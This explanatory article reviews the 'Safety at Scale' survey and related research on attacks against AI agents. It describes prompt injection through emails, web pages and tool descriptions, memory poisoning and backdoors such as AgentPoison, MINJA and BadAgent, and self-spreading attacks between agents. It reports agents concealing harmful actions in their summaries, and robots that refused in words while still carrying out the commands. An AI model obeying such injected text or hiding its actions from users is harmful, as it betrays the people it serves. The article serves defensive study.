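# Xingjun Ma's "Safety at Scale" on safety threats to AI agents

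## The survey and how it classifies threats to agents

*Safety at Scale* (2025) surveys research on attacks against large AI models and defences against those attacks. Xingjun Ma, of Fudan University in China, led it with 47 co-authors. The survey covers five kinds of model: vision models, large language models, models that learn to match pictures with text, models that answer questions about pictures, and diffusion models, which generate images. The sixth category is agents, which use one or more of these models to carry out tasks and have their own chapter, "Agent Safety".

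Ma's team searched for papers by keyword, removed by hand those that were not technical or not about safety, and gave each remaining paper a category and subcategory. The survey contains no new experiments. They claim novelty mostly for the survey's breadth. They list 12 other surveys from 2024 and 2025, of which five covered agents built on language models and only one covered agents that also work from images.

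### What an agent is

An agent is a system in which a large model chooses actions in a loop. The model can call tools, which are programs such as a web search, and look up records kept in memory. After each action, it receives an observation, which is whatever comes back from its surroundings.

One example of an agent is an assistant that reads a user's email, searches the web, keeps notes and can send messages. The user asks it to arrange a visit from a plumber. The software around the model sends it the request, standing instructions from the company that built the assistant, and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call to search the inbox for earlier emails from plumbers. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model reads the longer input and picks its next action, perhaps a web search for the plumber's opening hours, followed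 by a message proposing Tuesday morning. Then it saves a note that the user prefers mornings. If the boiler breaks next month, the software can fetch that note and add it to the model's input.

The agent chapter divides memory into short-term and long-term. Short-term memory is the running record of the current task, which in the example consists of the requests, emails and search results so far. Long-term memory is an external store, such as the notes. Many agents read it through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches stored documents that resemble the current query and adds them to the model's input.

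In this design, the user's request, the plumber's email, a stranger's web page and a note from last month all reach the model as text in the same input. *Safety at Scale* calls this the agent's "unified message processing core" and argues that attackers end up exploiting it whatever method they use. Only the user and the company should give the agent orders, but nothing in the text itself enforces that.

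### The categories

Ma keeps a public list of the papers on GitHub at *xingjunm/Awesome-Large-Model-Safety*. Its section on agents has eight main topics, and the email assistant can illustrate most of them.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads while working, and the agent obeys them. For the assistant, that content could be the plumber's email or the web page with the opening hours. A memory attack plants something in the assistant's notes for it to retrieve and act on later. A tool-calling attack makes the assistant choose the wrong tool, pass harmful arguments to a tool or trust a malicious one. This category includes attacks on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools.

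"Safety at Scale" then has headings for particular kinds of agent. If the assistant looked at screenshots of the inbox instead of reading only text, it would be a VLM agent, which is built on a vision-language model. If the plumber's firm also had an assistant and the two negotiated a time, they would form a multi-agent system. An embodied agent controls a physical body, such as a robot or a vehicle.

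The remaining two topics are "Agentic attacks and defenses" and benchmarks. The first covers papers in which the agent is the attacker or the guard, such as an agent that breaks into websites or one that checks another agent's actions against a safety policy. Benchmarks are the standard sets of test cases that researchers use to compare agents.

The table gives the number of entries under each topic, based on a recount of the list. The list does not separate agentic attacks from agentic defences, so the table follows the chapter for that split.

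| Topic | What the heading names | Attack entries | Defence entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | a route of attack | 9 | 7 |
| Memory | a part of the agent | 12 | 7 |
| Tool calling | a part of the agent | 8 | 4 |
| VLM agents | a type of agent | 8 | 4 |
| Multi-agent systems | a group of agents | 9 | 6 |
| Embodied agents | a type of agent | 13 | 4 |
| Agentic attacks and defences | a use of agents | 6 | 3 |
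| Benchmarks | a kind of test | 25 entries, not split | |

The chapter arranges the same topics in four levels. The first level, the foundation, is indirect prompt injection. The component level covers memory, tool calling and image processing, and the system level covers multi-agent systems and embodied agents. The fourth level covers agentic attacks and defences. A separate section on benchmarks follows.

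As the second column of the table suggests, some of these headings name the route of attack and others name the kind of agent attacked, so one attack can belong under several of them. For example, the survey lists three similar attacks under different headings. Greshake and colleagues' 2023 attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which hid instructions in a web page, is under indirect prompt injection. WIPI also hides instructions in web pages, but it is under tool calling. EIA does much the same to agents that browse websites, and it is under VLM agents.

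The boundaries of the memory category are also unclear. PANDORA and PoisonedRAG both plant documents for retrieval, but the chapter lists PANDORA under indirect prompt injection and PoisonedRAG under memory, even though PANDORA's full title describes it as poisoning of retrieval-augmented generation. The chapter also lists BadAgent under memory, although its attacker changes the model's parameters during training and never touches the notes, because it treats the parameters as another form of memory.

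"Safety at Scale" acknowledges that its topics overlap, noting that attacks on particular components "often rely on IPI as the delivery mechanism", where IPI stands for indirect prompt injection. Because of this overlap, a reader can't treat the topics as separate risks and add them up. A low paper count under one heading also doesn't mean that researchers have neglected the threat, since the relevant papers may be under another. A grid with the route of attack along one side and the type of agent along the other would probably have been cleaner.

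"Safety at Scale" has the same mixture in its overall list of ten attack types. Nine describe what the attacker does, such as poisoning training data or extracting a copy of a model, while the tenth, "agent attacks", describes only the target.

### How the agent part grew

Agents were a small part of the survey at first. Ma and co-authors posted the first version in February 2025, with a title that mentioned "Large Model Safety" but not agents. The reference list of an early version has about 16 works on agents.

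The introduction to the GitHub list still has the figures from that period. It gives a total of 390 technical papers and says that language models and diffusion models account for over 60% of them. In the finished text of *Safety at Scale* the total is 574, and agents have joined the other two at the top, with the three together making up 71.32%. (The bibliography runs to 706 entries, but that number includes datasets, models and background reading, so it is not a count of papers reviewed.)

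A major revision, which the authors completed in August 2025, added most of the agent categories. The title gained the words "and Agent" around the same time. The dates on the list fit this history. Of the 75 entries on memory, tool calling, VLM agents, multi-agent systems and embodied agents, 28 are from 2025, and several of those date from May or June, months after the first version.

Ma, Gao and colleagues published the final version of "Safety at Scale" on 15 September 2025 in the journal *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security*. Some citations of the same article, including the one that xingjunm recommends on GitHub, give the year as 2026 and a different page range.

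### More attacks than defences

Those five topics have 50 attack entries and 25 defence entries, a ratio of two to one. Adding indirect prompt injection brings the totals to 59 and 32. Across all the model types in the survey, attacks make up 60% of the research and defences 40%, so the agent part has a larger share of attacks than the survey as a whole. Embodied agents have the widest gap, with 13 attack entries and 4 defence entries.

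The numbers need some correction, though. A paper on planting hidden triggers in the examples an agent learns from appears under both memory and embodied agents. X-Teaming appears under multi-agent systems as both an attack and a defence, which is reasonable because it includes an attack method and training data for resisting that attack. The memory attacks include a paper about diffusion models that has nothing to do with agents. This looks like a mistake, because the chapter has TrojanRAG, an attack on retrieval, at the same point.

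A larger problem is that the survey counts work as an attack even when it involves no attacker, as in four of its 13 entries on embodied agents. Two are benchmarks for robots and simulated agents, one measures how often such agents hallucinate, and one tests whether robot models can handle unfamiliar tasks. The chapter groups these under "red teaming", which means deliberately searching a system for weaknesses. They do show ways an agent can fail, but only through ordinary mistakes.

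The defence column also includes work that is not specific to agents. All four defences for VLM agents protect vision-language models in general, and one of them is partly a tool for cleaning up image datasets. Audit-LLM, listed under multi-agent defences, uses several agents to search computer logs for disloyal employees, so it protects the employer rather than the agents.

Removing the repeated paper, the stray one and the four studies with no attacker leaves 44 attack entries, and removing the four general VLM defences and Audit-LLM leaves 20 defence entries. The ratio is still roughly two to one, so careless filing does not explain the imbalance.

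The imbalance is harder to interpret, because it measures what researchers publish rather than how well defended a given agent is. Researchers can publish an attack after breaking one system, but a convincing defence has to hold up against attacks that its inventors didn't think of. A single defence can also cover many attacks. For example, training a model to rank the user's instructions above text from a tool should help against instructions injected into emails, web pages and search results. Ma and the co-authors treat the gap as a reason to shift research towards defence, which seems reasonable.

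### Who wrote the chapter, and what it leaves out

*Safety at Scale* lists 48 authors. According to its statement of author contributions, Ma designed the overall structure, organised the review, wrote the sections on open challenges and the conclusion, and prepared the final manuscript. Yu-Gang Jiang, also at Fudan, initiated and supervised the project. Yutao Wu, of Deakin University in Australia, designed the structure of the agent section and wrote its first draft. Several other co-authors then contributed ideas on prompt injection and tool use and helped refine the structure. "Ma's classification" is therefore a convenient label, since the agent part is largely Wu's work.

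Some contributors to the agent section also wrote papers that appear in it. Bo Li, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, co-wrote at least eight of the works listed there, including the memory attack AgentPoison and the guard system ShieldAgent. Such overlap is normal for a survey by active researchers, and a keyword search would likely have found those papers anyway. Still, the overlap is a reason not to treat the space a method gets as an independent judgement of its importance.

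The most serious limit of "Safety at Scale" is that it deliberately leaves out "technical details and experimental analyses" to stay readable, giving only each paper's main idea and approach. Most papers in the agent chapter get a sentence or two. The chapter gives a numerical success rate for only two attacks, BadRAG and WIPI, and few details of the test conditions. It is a good guide to which attacks exist and roughly how they work, but readers have to go to the original papers to find out how often an attack succeeds, against which model and with what defence switched on.

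The survey is also dated. The chapter's benchmark tables include models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced several times. On GitHub, xingjunm describes the August 2025 revision as the "final planned update" and warns that further substantial changes may not be possible. The list has had at least one addition since then, under a new heading at the top of the agent part. It is a 2026 paper, "Internal Safety Collapse in Frontier Large Language Models", with Yutao Wu as first author and Ma as a co-author.

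## Attacks through tools and the environment

### How indirect prompt injection works

Suppose a user makes a harmless request for a plumber, and the assistant's search of the inbox turns up a stranger's email because it mentions plumbing. Further down, the email contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address.

The stranger's paragraph reaches the model in the same input as the user's request. The model's developers trained it to follow instructions, but it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text it should only read. If it follows the paragraph, it calls one tool to find the bank statement and another to send it. Both are valid calls, so the software runs them. The same paragraph could also affect a chatbot without tools, but the result would only be an odd reply.

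Telling the model to ignore all instructions in emails wouldn't fix this, because users often want the assistant to follow such instructions. If the plumber writes back asking for a postcode, a useful assistant sends it. The model has to judge each time whether an instruction serves the user, and an attacker can write one that appears to.

The attacker also needs very little access. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), they only have to place content somewhere the agent will look, without reaching the conversation between the user and the agent. For an email assistant, that means knowing the user's address. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a carefully written email got past the product's safeguards and made it leak sensitive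 files.

*Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and found that prompt injection and the hijacking of agents through their tools still dominate research on agent security.

### Direct injection and tool-calling attacks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user who writes the prompt. If the plumber's firm had a booking chatbot on its website, a visitor could attack the firm by typing in text meant to override its standing instructions, perhaps to get a free visit. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes direct injection, which arrives in the user's input, from indirect injection, which arrives in a web page, a file or some other outside source.

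*Safety at Scale* lists nine attack entries under indirect prompt injection, but at least two are mainly about direct injection. One is Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 paper on making a model ignore its earlier instructions, and the other is Tensor Trust, an online game in which players type attacks against each other's defences.

Tool-calling attacks target an agent's use of its tools, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes them easy to carry out. An outside company can run a server that offers tools to any agent. The server supplies each tool's name and description, which the agent's software copies into the model's input. In MPMA, a 2025 attack, a server's owner words the descriptions so that models choose its tools over a competitor's, which could bring in fees or advertising money.

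Now suppose the assistant has a calendar tool whose description contains an instruction to include the user's recent emails in every call. This is a tool-calling attack because the attacker tampered with a tool description, but it is also indirect prompt injection because the model followed an instruction hidden in outside content. Researchers classify such attacks both ways. *Safety at Scale* puts attacks through MCP under tool calling, while *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts malicious tool specifications as indirect prompt injection. *Log-To-Leak* (2026), which is about attacks through MCP, calls them prompt injection in its full title.

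One way to separate the two is to ask whether the attack would still work if the model ignored every instruction in outside text. The calendar attack would fail, so it works by injection. But suppose a tool has an innocent description and contains code that secretly copies every message it sends. That attack would still work, because it doesn't require the model to follow any such instruction.

The right defence depends on where the malicious text appears. A tool description is in the agent's input before a task starts and stays there for every later task, so a filter that checks only emails and web pages will miss it. But a company can review a description before installing the tool and block later changes to it, which it can't do with incoming email.

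### Attacks on what an agent sees

A VLM agent works from screenshots, so an attacker can also target it through anything that appears on the screen. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added pop-ups to the screens of agents in two standard test environments. The agents clicked on the pop-ups 86% of the time on average, and their success rate on the original tasks fell by 47%. Most people would have closed them. Telling the agents to ignore the pop-ups didn't work as a defence.

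An attacker can also hide elements in a web page. In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) inserted elements such as form fields into copies of real web pages and made them hard or impossible to see. An agent filling in a form would then type the user's details into the attacker's field. The attack stole a specific piece of personal information in up to 70% of cases and the user's full request in 16%. The agent may still complete the form correctly, leaving the user no reason to suspect anything.

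Agents can make mistakes on a cluttered screen even without an attacker. In *Caution for the Environment*, Xinbei Ma (a different researcher from the survey's Xingjun Ma) and colleagues (2024) tested agents on screens with harmless but unrelated content, such as an advertisement beside what the user wanted. Even the strongest models they tested sometimes followed the distraction. *Safety at Scale* lists this paper among the attacks on VLM agents, which is not quite accurate, but the finding is relevant to defence because a filter that looks for malicious text would find nothing to remove from these screens.

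### When the agent controls a robot

A wrong tool call can make an embodied agent move in a way that injures someone nearby. Users can sometimes recover from a bad email sent by an assistant, but an injury from a robot arm may be permanent.

In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked robots that use a language model to turn spoken requests into movements. They found three weaknesses. An attacker could use a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) to make the robot accept a harmful command. The model could refuse in words while still issuing the command to move. It could also carry out a harmful request rephrased as a series of innocent-sounding movements, because it didn't understand what they would lead to. The team tested existing robot-control systems in simulation and with real robot arms.

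The mismatch between what the robot said and what it did is the most worrying of these results. Companies have mostly trained models to refuse in text, and an evaluator who read only the robot's replies would have scored some of those cases as safe.

In *BadRobot*, the attacker speaks to the robot, so the attack is closer to direct than to indirect injection. Robots also face attacks through their surroundings. Wang, Han and colleagues, whose work the survey also lists, placed a small printed patch in a robot's camera view, which disrupted its movements without giving it any instructions.

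### Early benchmarks

*InjecAgent* (2024), by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues, was the first benchmark for indirect prompt injection against agents with tools. In one test, a user asks the agent to fetch a review of a doctor, and the review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent books the appointment. The benchmark has 17 tools for the user's tasks and 62 for the attacker's goals, and the team used it to test 30 agents.

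In *InjecAgent*, 24% of the basic attacks achieved their stated goal against a GPT-4 agent that wrote out its reasoning before each action. Adding a stock phrase that pressed the model to obey raised this attack success rate to 47%. *InjecAgent* uses fixed tool results written in advance, so it measures how a model reacts to a poisoned result and leaves out most of the work an agent does before and after.

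Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a more realistic test in *AgentDojo*. Its agents work in simulated email, banking, travel and office-chat systems, where each tool call changes the system's state and affects what happens next. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. It records whether the agent finished the user's task as well as whether the attack worked, because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing. Attacks succeeded against the best agents less than 25% of the time, and adding a separate detector for injected text cut that to 8%.

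Both benchmarks used models that are now obsolete, and both used attacks that their creators had written in advance.

### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a more recent public competition, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models from late 2025 in 41 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%.

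In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack counts only if the assistant follows these instructions and gives the user a normal-looking summary.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates would be higher if an attack did not also have to be concealed in the model's reply to count as a success. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed the action in about half of those.

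| Kind of agent | Number of scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, such as shopping or home automation | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use, through screenshots and mouse clicks | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

Attack success rates depend heavily on who writes the attacks and what counts as an attempt, so the gap between these figures and *InjecAgent*'s 24% doesn't mean the problem has nearly gone. Newer models are probably better, but the competition's percentages include every failed experiment by every participant. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites an evaluation in which attacks on coding products, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, succeeded 50–80% of the time, far above the 2.51% in the table.

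Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model. These attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded against the other models 44–81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen succeeded against Opus. A company that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore underestimate how vulnerable it is.

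More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and the success rate of attacks against it was weak and not statistically significant. The company that trained the model seemed to matter more.

The team calls its rates an upper bound for attacks in a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while real attackers usually have to guess. But the rates are not a true upper bound, because they average over beginners and experts, and an expert would succeed more often than the average. Attackers can also try many times. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is about 39%.

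### Defences that rely on a model's judgement

One defence in *Safety at Scale* is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained a model on examples of conflicting instructions so that it learned to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a tool's output. The email assistant would then give the stranger's paragraph the lowest priority. OpenAI developed this method, and its GPT-5 models were among the harder ones to attack in the competition, so this training probably makes a model less likely to obey the wrong source, though it can still happen.

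Spotlighting makes it easier for a model to recognize where text came from. Hines and colleagues (2024), at Microsoft, marked outside text, for example by putting a special character between all the words, and told the model never to obey text marked this way. In their tests on GPT models, this cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%.

Zhu and colleagues got a very different result on smaller open models, using *AgentDojo*'s banking tasks and four types of attack. Attackers hijacked Qwen-3-14B in 81.94% of tests without a defence and 88.72% with spotlighting. The rate also rose slightly on Qwen-2.5-14B and stayed at 99.65% on Mistral-7B. Five other simple defences, including a warning in the prompt and a second model acting as judge, did little better. The team suggests that the extra text can distract a model. These small models may also be too poor at following formatting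 rules for spotlighting to work.

Task Shield (Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to compare each instruction and tool call with the user's original request, and blocks those that don't serve it. It should, for example, stop an agent that was asked to arrange a plumber from forwarding a bank statement. On *AgentDojo*, with GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate fell to about 2%, and the agent still completed almost 70% of its tasks. Task Shield would probably have more trouble with the competition's attacks, because its organisers chose harmful actions that resemble the user's task, such as marking an email as read when the user wants an inbox sorted.

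### When attackers adapt to the defence

Most of these results come from attacks written without the defence in mind. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) used automatic methods to search for wording that would get past each of eight defences, including detectors, warnings in the prompt, markers around outside text and extra training. They broke all eight, with attack success rates above 50%.

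The agents in that study used small open models, and the attacker could use the models' internal workings to guide the search. An outsider attacking a commercial product can't do that directly, so the 50% figure doesn't predict how often such attacks would succeed. The result is still good evidence that a low attack success rate means little until someone has deliberately tried to beat the defence. On GitHub, xingjunm makes a similar point under the heading "Static Evaluations Create a False Sense of Safety".

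Zhu and colleagues prefer a defence in which a simple classifier reads a model's internal activity just as a tool result arrives and predicts whether the result will hijack the agent. On Qwen3-8B it caught 97% of hijacked runs, with false alarms on 5% of normal ones. These figures call for the same caution, because the training and test data contained the same types of attack and nobody tried to write text that would fool the classifier.

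Zhan's finding doesn't apply to designs that limit what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In one, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside content. The assistant might commit to searching the inbox, looking up the opening hours and sending one message to the plumber. The stranger's paragraph can't add a second message, because the software runs only the calls on the list.

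In another pattern, a model with no tools reads the emails and passes on only a specific item, such as a date, while a separate model that never sees the emails chooses the actions. These protections depend on the software enforcing the limits correctly, not on either model recognising an attack, so an attacker can't defeat them with better wording alone.

An assistant with a fixed plan can't respond to something it learns halfway through, such as an email from the plumber asking the user to fill in a form first. The restrictions also don't stop an attacker from corrupting the information that gets through. A false email could give the wrong opening hours. If the task is to pay the plumber, it could give the wrong account number, and the assistant would follow its approved plan and send the money there.

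## Attacks that persist in memory or spread between agents

### Why a stored record is dangerous

An injected instruction normally lasts only as long as the conversation it appears in. Once the email assistant has arranged the plumber's visit and the user starts a new conversation, the stranger's paragraph is no longer in the model's input. But suppose the assistant saved a note based on that paragraph, saying that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. The software may fetch the note months later during an unrelated task, even if the user has deleted the email. If several people share the assistant's memory, the note can also affect someone who never received the email.

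*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, divides an agent's use of memory into two steps. After each session, the agent updates its memory from the session record, including tool results. Before the next session, it retrieves memories that seem relevant to the new request. The benchmark's attacker tampers with a tool result in one session and does not interfere with later sessions. Indirect prompt injection can therefore deliver a memory attack, and a filter on incoming text can stop it only when the tampered result arrives.

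### How an agent chooses what to retrieve

An agent may have thousands of stored records, far too many to add to the model's input each time. The software picks a few with the help of an encoder, a small model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software compares the embedding of the new request, E(q), with the embedding of each record, E(k), usually by cosine similarity:

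similarity = E(q) · E(k) / (|E(q)| × |E(k)|)

The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the request has the embedding (1, 0), a record with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 and one with (0, 1) scores 0. The software adds the highest-scoring records to the model's input, and the model uses them as examples of how to handle the request.

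The score doesn't depend on whether a record is true or who wrote it. An attacker who can write a record that resembles the right request can get the agent to read it.

### AgentPoison

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) creates one by poisoning an agent's stored records, without changing the model. Each poisoned record pairs a harmful action with an ordinary request that contains a short trigger phrase. When a user's request contains the same phrase, the software retrieves the poisoned records and the model copies the action.

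The hard part is finding a phrase that reliably retrieves the poisoned records. The team used an automatic search that changed the phrase a little at a time. It favoured phrases that moved the embeddings of requests containing them close together and away from those of the normal records, so that only those requests would land near the poisoned records. The search also favoured phrases that read naturally and led the model to take the harmful action.

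Chen's team tested agents for driving, question answering and health records, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models. They added 20 poisoned records to the driving agent's 23,000, 4 to the question-answering agent's 10,000 and 2 to the health agent's 700. (The abstract puts the poisoned share below 0.1% for every agent, but for the health agent it is about 0.3%.)

In 81% of tests on average, every record the agent retrieved was poisoned. The attacker's intended outcome, such as a collision, followed in 63% of tests. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1%, so an operator watching normal performance would not notice the attack. The attack success rate of above 80% given in the abstract matches the retrieval figure, but 63% is closer to what most readers would mean by success.

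Even the 63% probably includes some ordinary mistakes. In one test, an older attack scored 45% on the final outcome even though the question-answering agent almost never retrieved the attack's records and never took the target action. That agent answered correctly only about half the time even without an attack.

The attacker must also be able to write to the agent's database, perhaps by editing a public page that it copies, and the trigger has to appear in the user's request. An outsider usually can't arrange that for someone else's email assistant.

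### Poisoning memory with ordinary queries

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries and read the replies. The attack, MINJA, works because the agent saves its past work in a memory that all its users share and later uses that work as examples.

An attacker might want a hospital's agent to return patient B's prescriptions when asked about patient A. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look up B instead. The agent produces reasoning that leads from A to B, then saves it with the question. The attacker asks more questions like this, each time with less of the explanation, and the agent keeps making the same mistake because it retrieves its earlier mistakes as examples. Eventually the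 memory contains plain questions about A, each followed by reasoning that leads to B, and the agent retrieves these records when a doctor asks about A.

Dong's team tested a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each pair of items to be swapped, they sent 10 or 15 attack queries, mixed at random with 30 or 50 harmless ones from other users. The agents produced the misdirected reasoning for 98.2% of the attack queries. Victims' later queries went wrong 76.8% of the time, ranging from 57% for swapped patients to 99% for swapped products with GPT-4o.

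The memories in these tests were very small, and the attack may be weaker against a large one. When Dong's team raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapped patients fell from 69% to 31%, although it stayed above 80% for medications and products. Dong's tests on the health agent started with only four records in its memory. Chen and colleagues had already found that almost any attack worked on this agent with a memory that small, so they enlarged it to 700 records.

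The assumption that users share a memory matters even more. It is plausible for a shop's or hospital's agent, but a personal email assistant has no reason to learn from strangers' conversations. Dong and colleagues reply, correctly, that an attacker could get around separate memories by hijacking the victim's account, but someone who controls the account can usually do worse things than plant a misleading note.

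The attacks were difficult to detect. The team asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious queries, using a prompt written for the health agent, and it caught 131 of 135 attacks on patient records. With the same prompt, it caught none of the 135 attacks on the shopping agent. With a more general prompt, it caught 53 of those but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries about patients.

### Stored instructions in newer models

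Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They planted instructions about tools, such as always using a particular one, rather than false facts. They made a safe and a risky version of each of 36 tools in each of two popular agent frameworks. They cleared the conversation before the main tests, so that only the stored instruction could affect the result.

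Planted instructions led agents to choose the risky tool in 97–100% of trials and to use tools in an unsafe order, such as transferring money before checking the payment, in 53–69%. Both rates were zero when there was no planted instruction or only a harmless one. The effect lasted more than 30 rounds of conversation, and telling the agent to correct its behaviour didn't fix it.

The near-perfect rates are less surprising than they sound, because people give agents memory so that they will follow stored preferences, and a preference for a risky email tool reaches the model in the same form as a preference for morning appointments. The rates also apply only once the instruction is in memory, and an attacker still has to get it there. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that newer models will solve the problem by recognising harmful instructions in memory.

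### Is a backdoor in the model a memory attack?

*Safety at Scale* classifies BadAgent, a 2024 attack by Wang and colleagues, as a memory attack, even though its backdoor is in the model's weights. The attacker tampers with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, so that certain inputs trigger harmful actions.

For someone trying to remove an attack, it matters a great deal where the attack is stored:

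| Where the attack is stored | How it gets there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation record | The agent reads malicious text during a task | Ending the session, if the agent saved nothing from it |
| Notes or knowledge base | The attacker writes to the store, or gets the agent to do so | Finding and deleting the bad records |
| Model weights | The attacker tampers with training or supplies a tampered model | Replacing the model, or retraining it if that works |

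BadAgent's backdoor is in the model's weights, so wiping all of an assistant's notes would not remove it. Nobody can read through the weights to find and delete something suspicious, as they could with notes. According to *Safety at Scale*, the backdoor even survives further fine-tuning on clean data. The useful precautions come before the model is used, such as getting it from a trusted supplier and checking the training data.

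The published chapter only partly separates the three. It distinguishes short-term memory, long-term memory and "parametric memory", meaning the weights. It defines memory poisoning as needing no hidden trigger, but puts BadAgent in that category even though BadAgent has one. The chapter also lists another attack that changes the weights, by Yang and colleagues, among the backdoors in long-term memory. The section on memory defences covers short-term and long-term memory but not weights, so it doesn't help readers defend against BadAgent.

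### Defending the memory

One defense, TrustRAG (Zhou and colleagues, 2025), filters retrieved documents before the model relies on them, by grouping them by similarity and drawing on what the model already knows. Grouping can help because documents planted for the same query often resemble one another more than legitimate documents do. *AgentPoison*'s records should be easy to spot this way because the attack packs them close together. MINJA's records would be harder to spot because Dong and colleagues found their embeddings thoroughly mixed with those of harmless records.

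RobustRAG, a defence by Chong Xiang and colleagues (2024), has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. Suppose a simplified version uses a majority vote, and the assistant retrieves ten documents that give the plumber's opening hours, two of them written by an attacker. Those two can't influence how the model reads the other eight, so they can change at most two votes. If the other eight agree, the attacker can't change the answer. This limit can be proved, so unlike most defences, RobustRAG doesn't depend on guessing which attacks people will try.

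The bound holds only while the attacker controls a limited number of the retrieved passages. Chen and colleagues point out that *AgentPoison* can make all of them malicious, which leaves no votes from clean passages. They didn't report testing RobustRAG, but the argument seems right, and their 81% retrieval figure counts exactly the cases in which every retrieved passage is malicious. Voting also suits questions with one short answer better than tasks in which an agent must combine several records, such as matching a quote in one email to an appointment in another.

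Neither approach controls who can write to the memory. AgentSafe, also listed in *Safety at Scale*, sorts stored information by privilege level and checks an agent's access before it reads or writes. A simpler version for the email assistant might label each note with its source and never let a note from a stranger's email authorise a payment. This would limit the damage even when nobody recognises the note as malicious.

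### Three ways to attack a group of agents

When agents exchange messages, one agent's output becomes another's input. *Safety at Scale* describes three attacks that exploit this in different ways.

In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari showed that a malicious message can copy itself from one agent to the next, much like a computer virus. An agent that reads the message repeats it in its output, which the next agent then reads. If the plumber's assistant received such a message from one customer, it could pass it to every other customer's assistant.

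Ju and colleagues (2024) planted fabricated facts in a community of agents, and the agents spread them in conversation. A false claim, such as one about a plumber's licence, need not contain any instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss it. The agents that repeat it may have no malicious purpose.

He et al. (2025) built an attacker agent that intercepts and rewrites messages, while the agents that send and receive them work normally. They tested the attack on AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, three systems for building teams of agents.

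Digital signatures, which reveal whether anyone has altered a message, should stop most tampering of this kind. They wouldn't stop a self-copying message or a false claim, because the agent that sends it also wrote it. The chapter groups Ju's attack with He's as "infiltration", which hides this difference.

### How an infection spreads in Agent Smith

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) worked out how fast an attack could spread through a large population of agents. Their agents chat about images. In each round, the software pairs all the agents at random, and one agent in each pair asks the other a question. The questioner chooses an image from its album, a memory of its most recent images, and sends it with the question. The answerer then saves the image to its own album.

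The attacker alters an image slightly and puts it in one agent's album. The alterations make agents choose this image over others and produce a harmful sentence when they see it. The share of agents carrying the image changes from round to round like this:

c(t+1) = (1 − γ) × c(t) + β × c(t) × (1 − c(t)) / 2

- c(t) is the share of agents that carry the image at the start of round t.
- β is the chance that a questioner with the image passes it to an answerer without it.
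- γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image during a round, for example because newer images push it out of the album.

The formula divides by two because only half the agents ask questions in any round. Gu's team counts an agent as infected only if it carries the image and behaves harmfully. If a carrier behaves harmfully with probability α, the infected share is p(t) = α × c(t).

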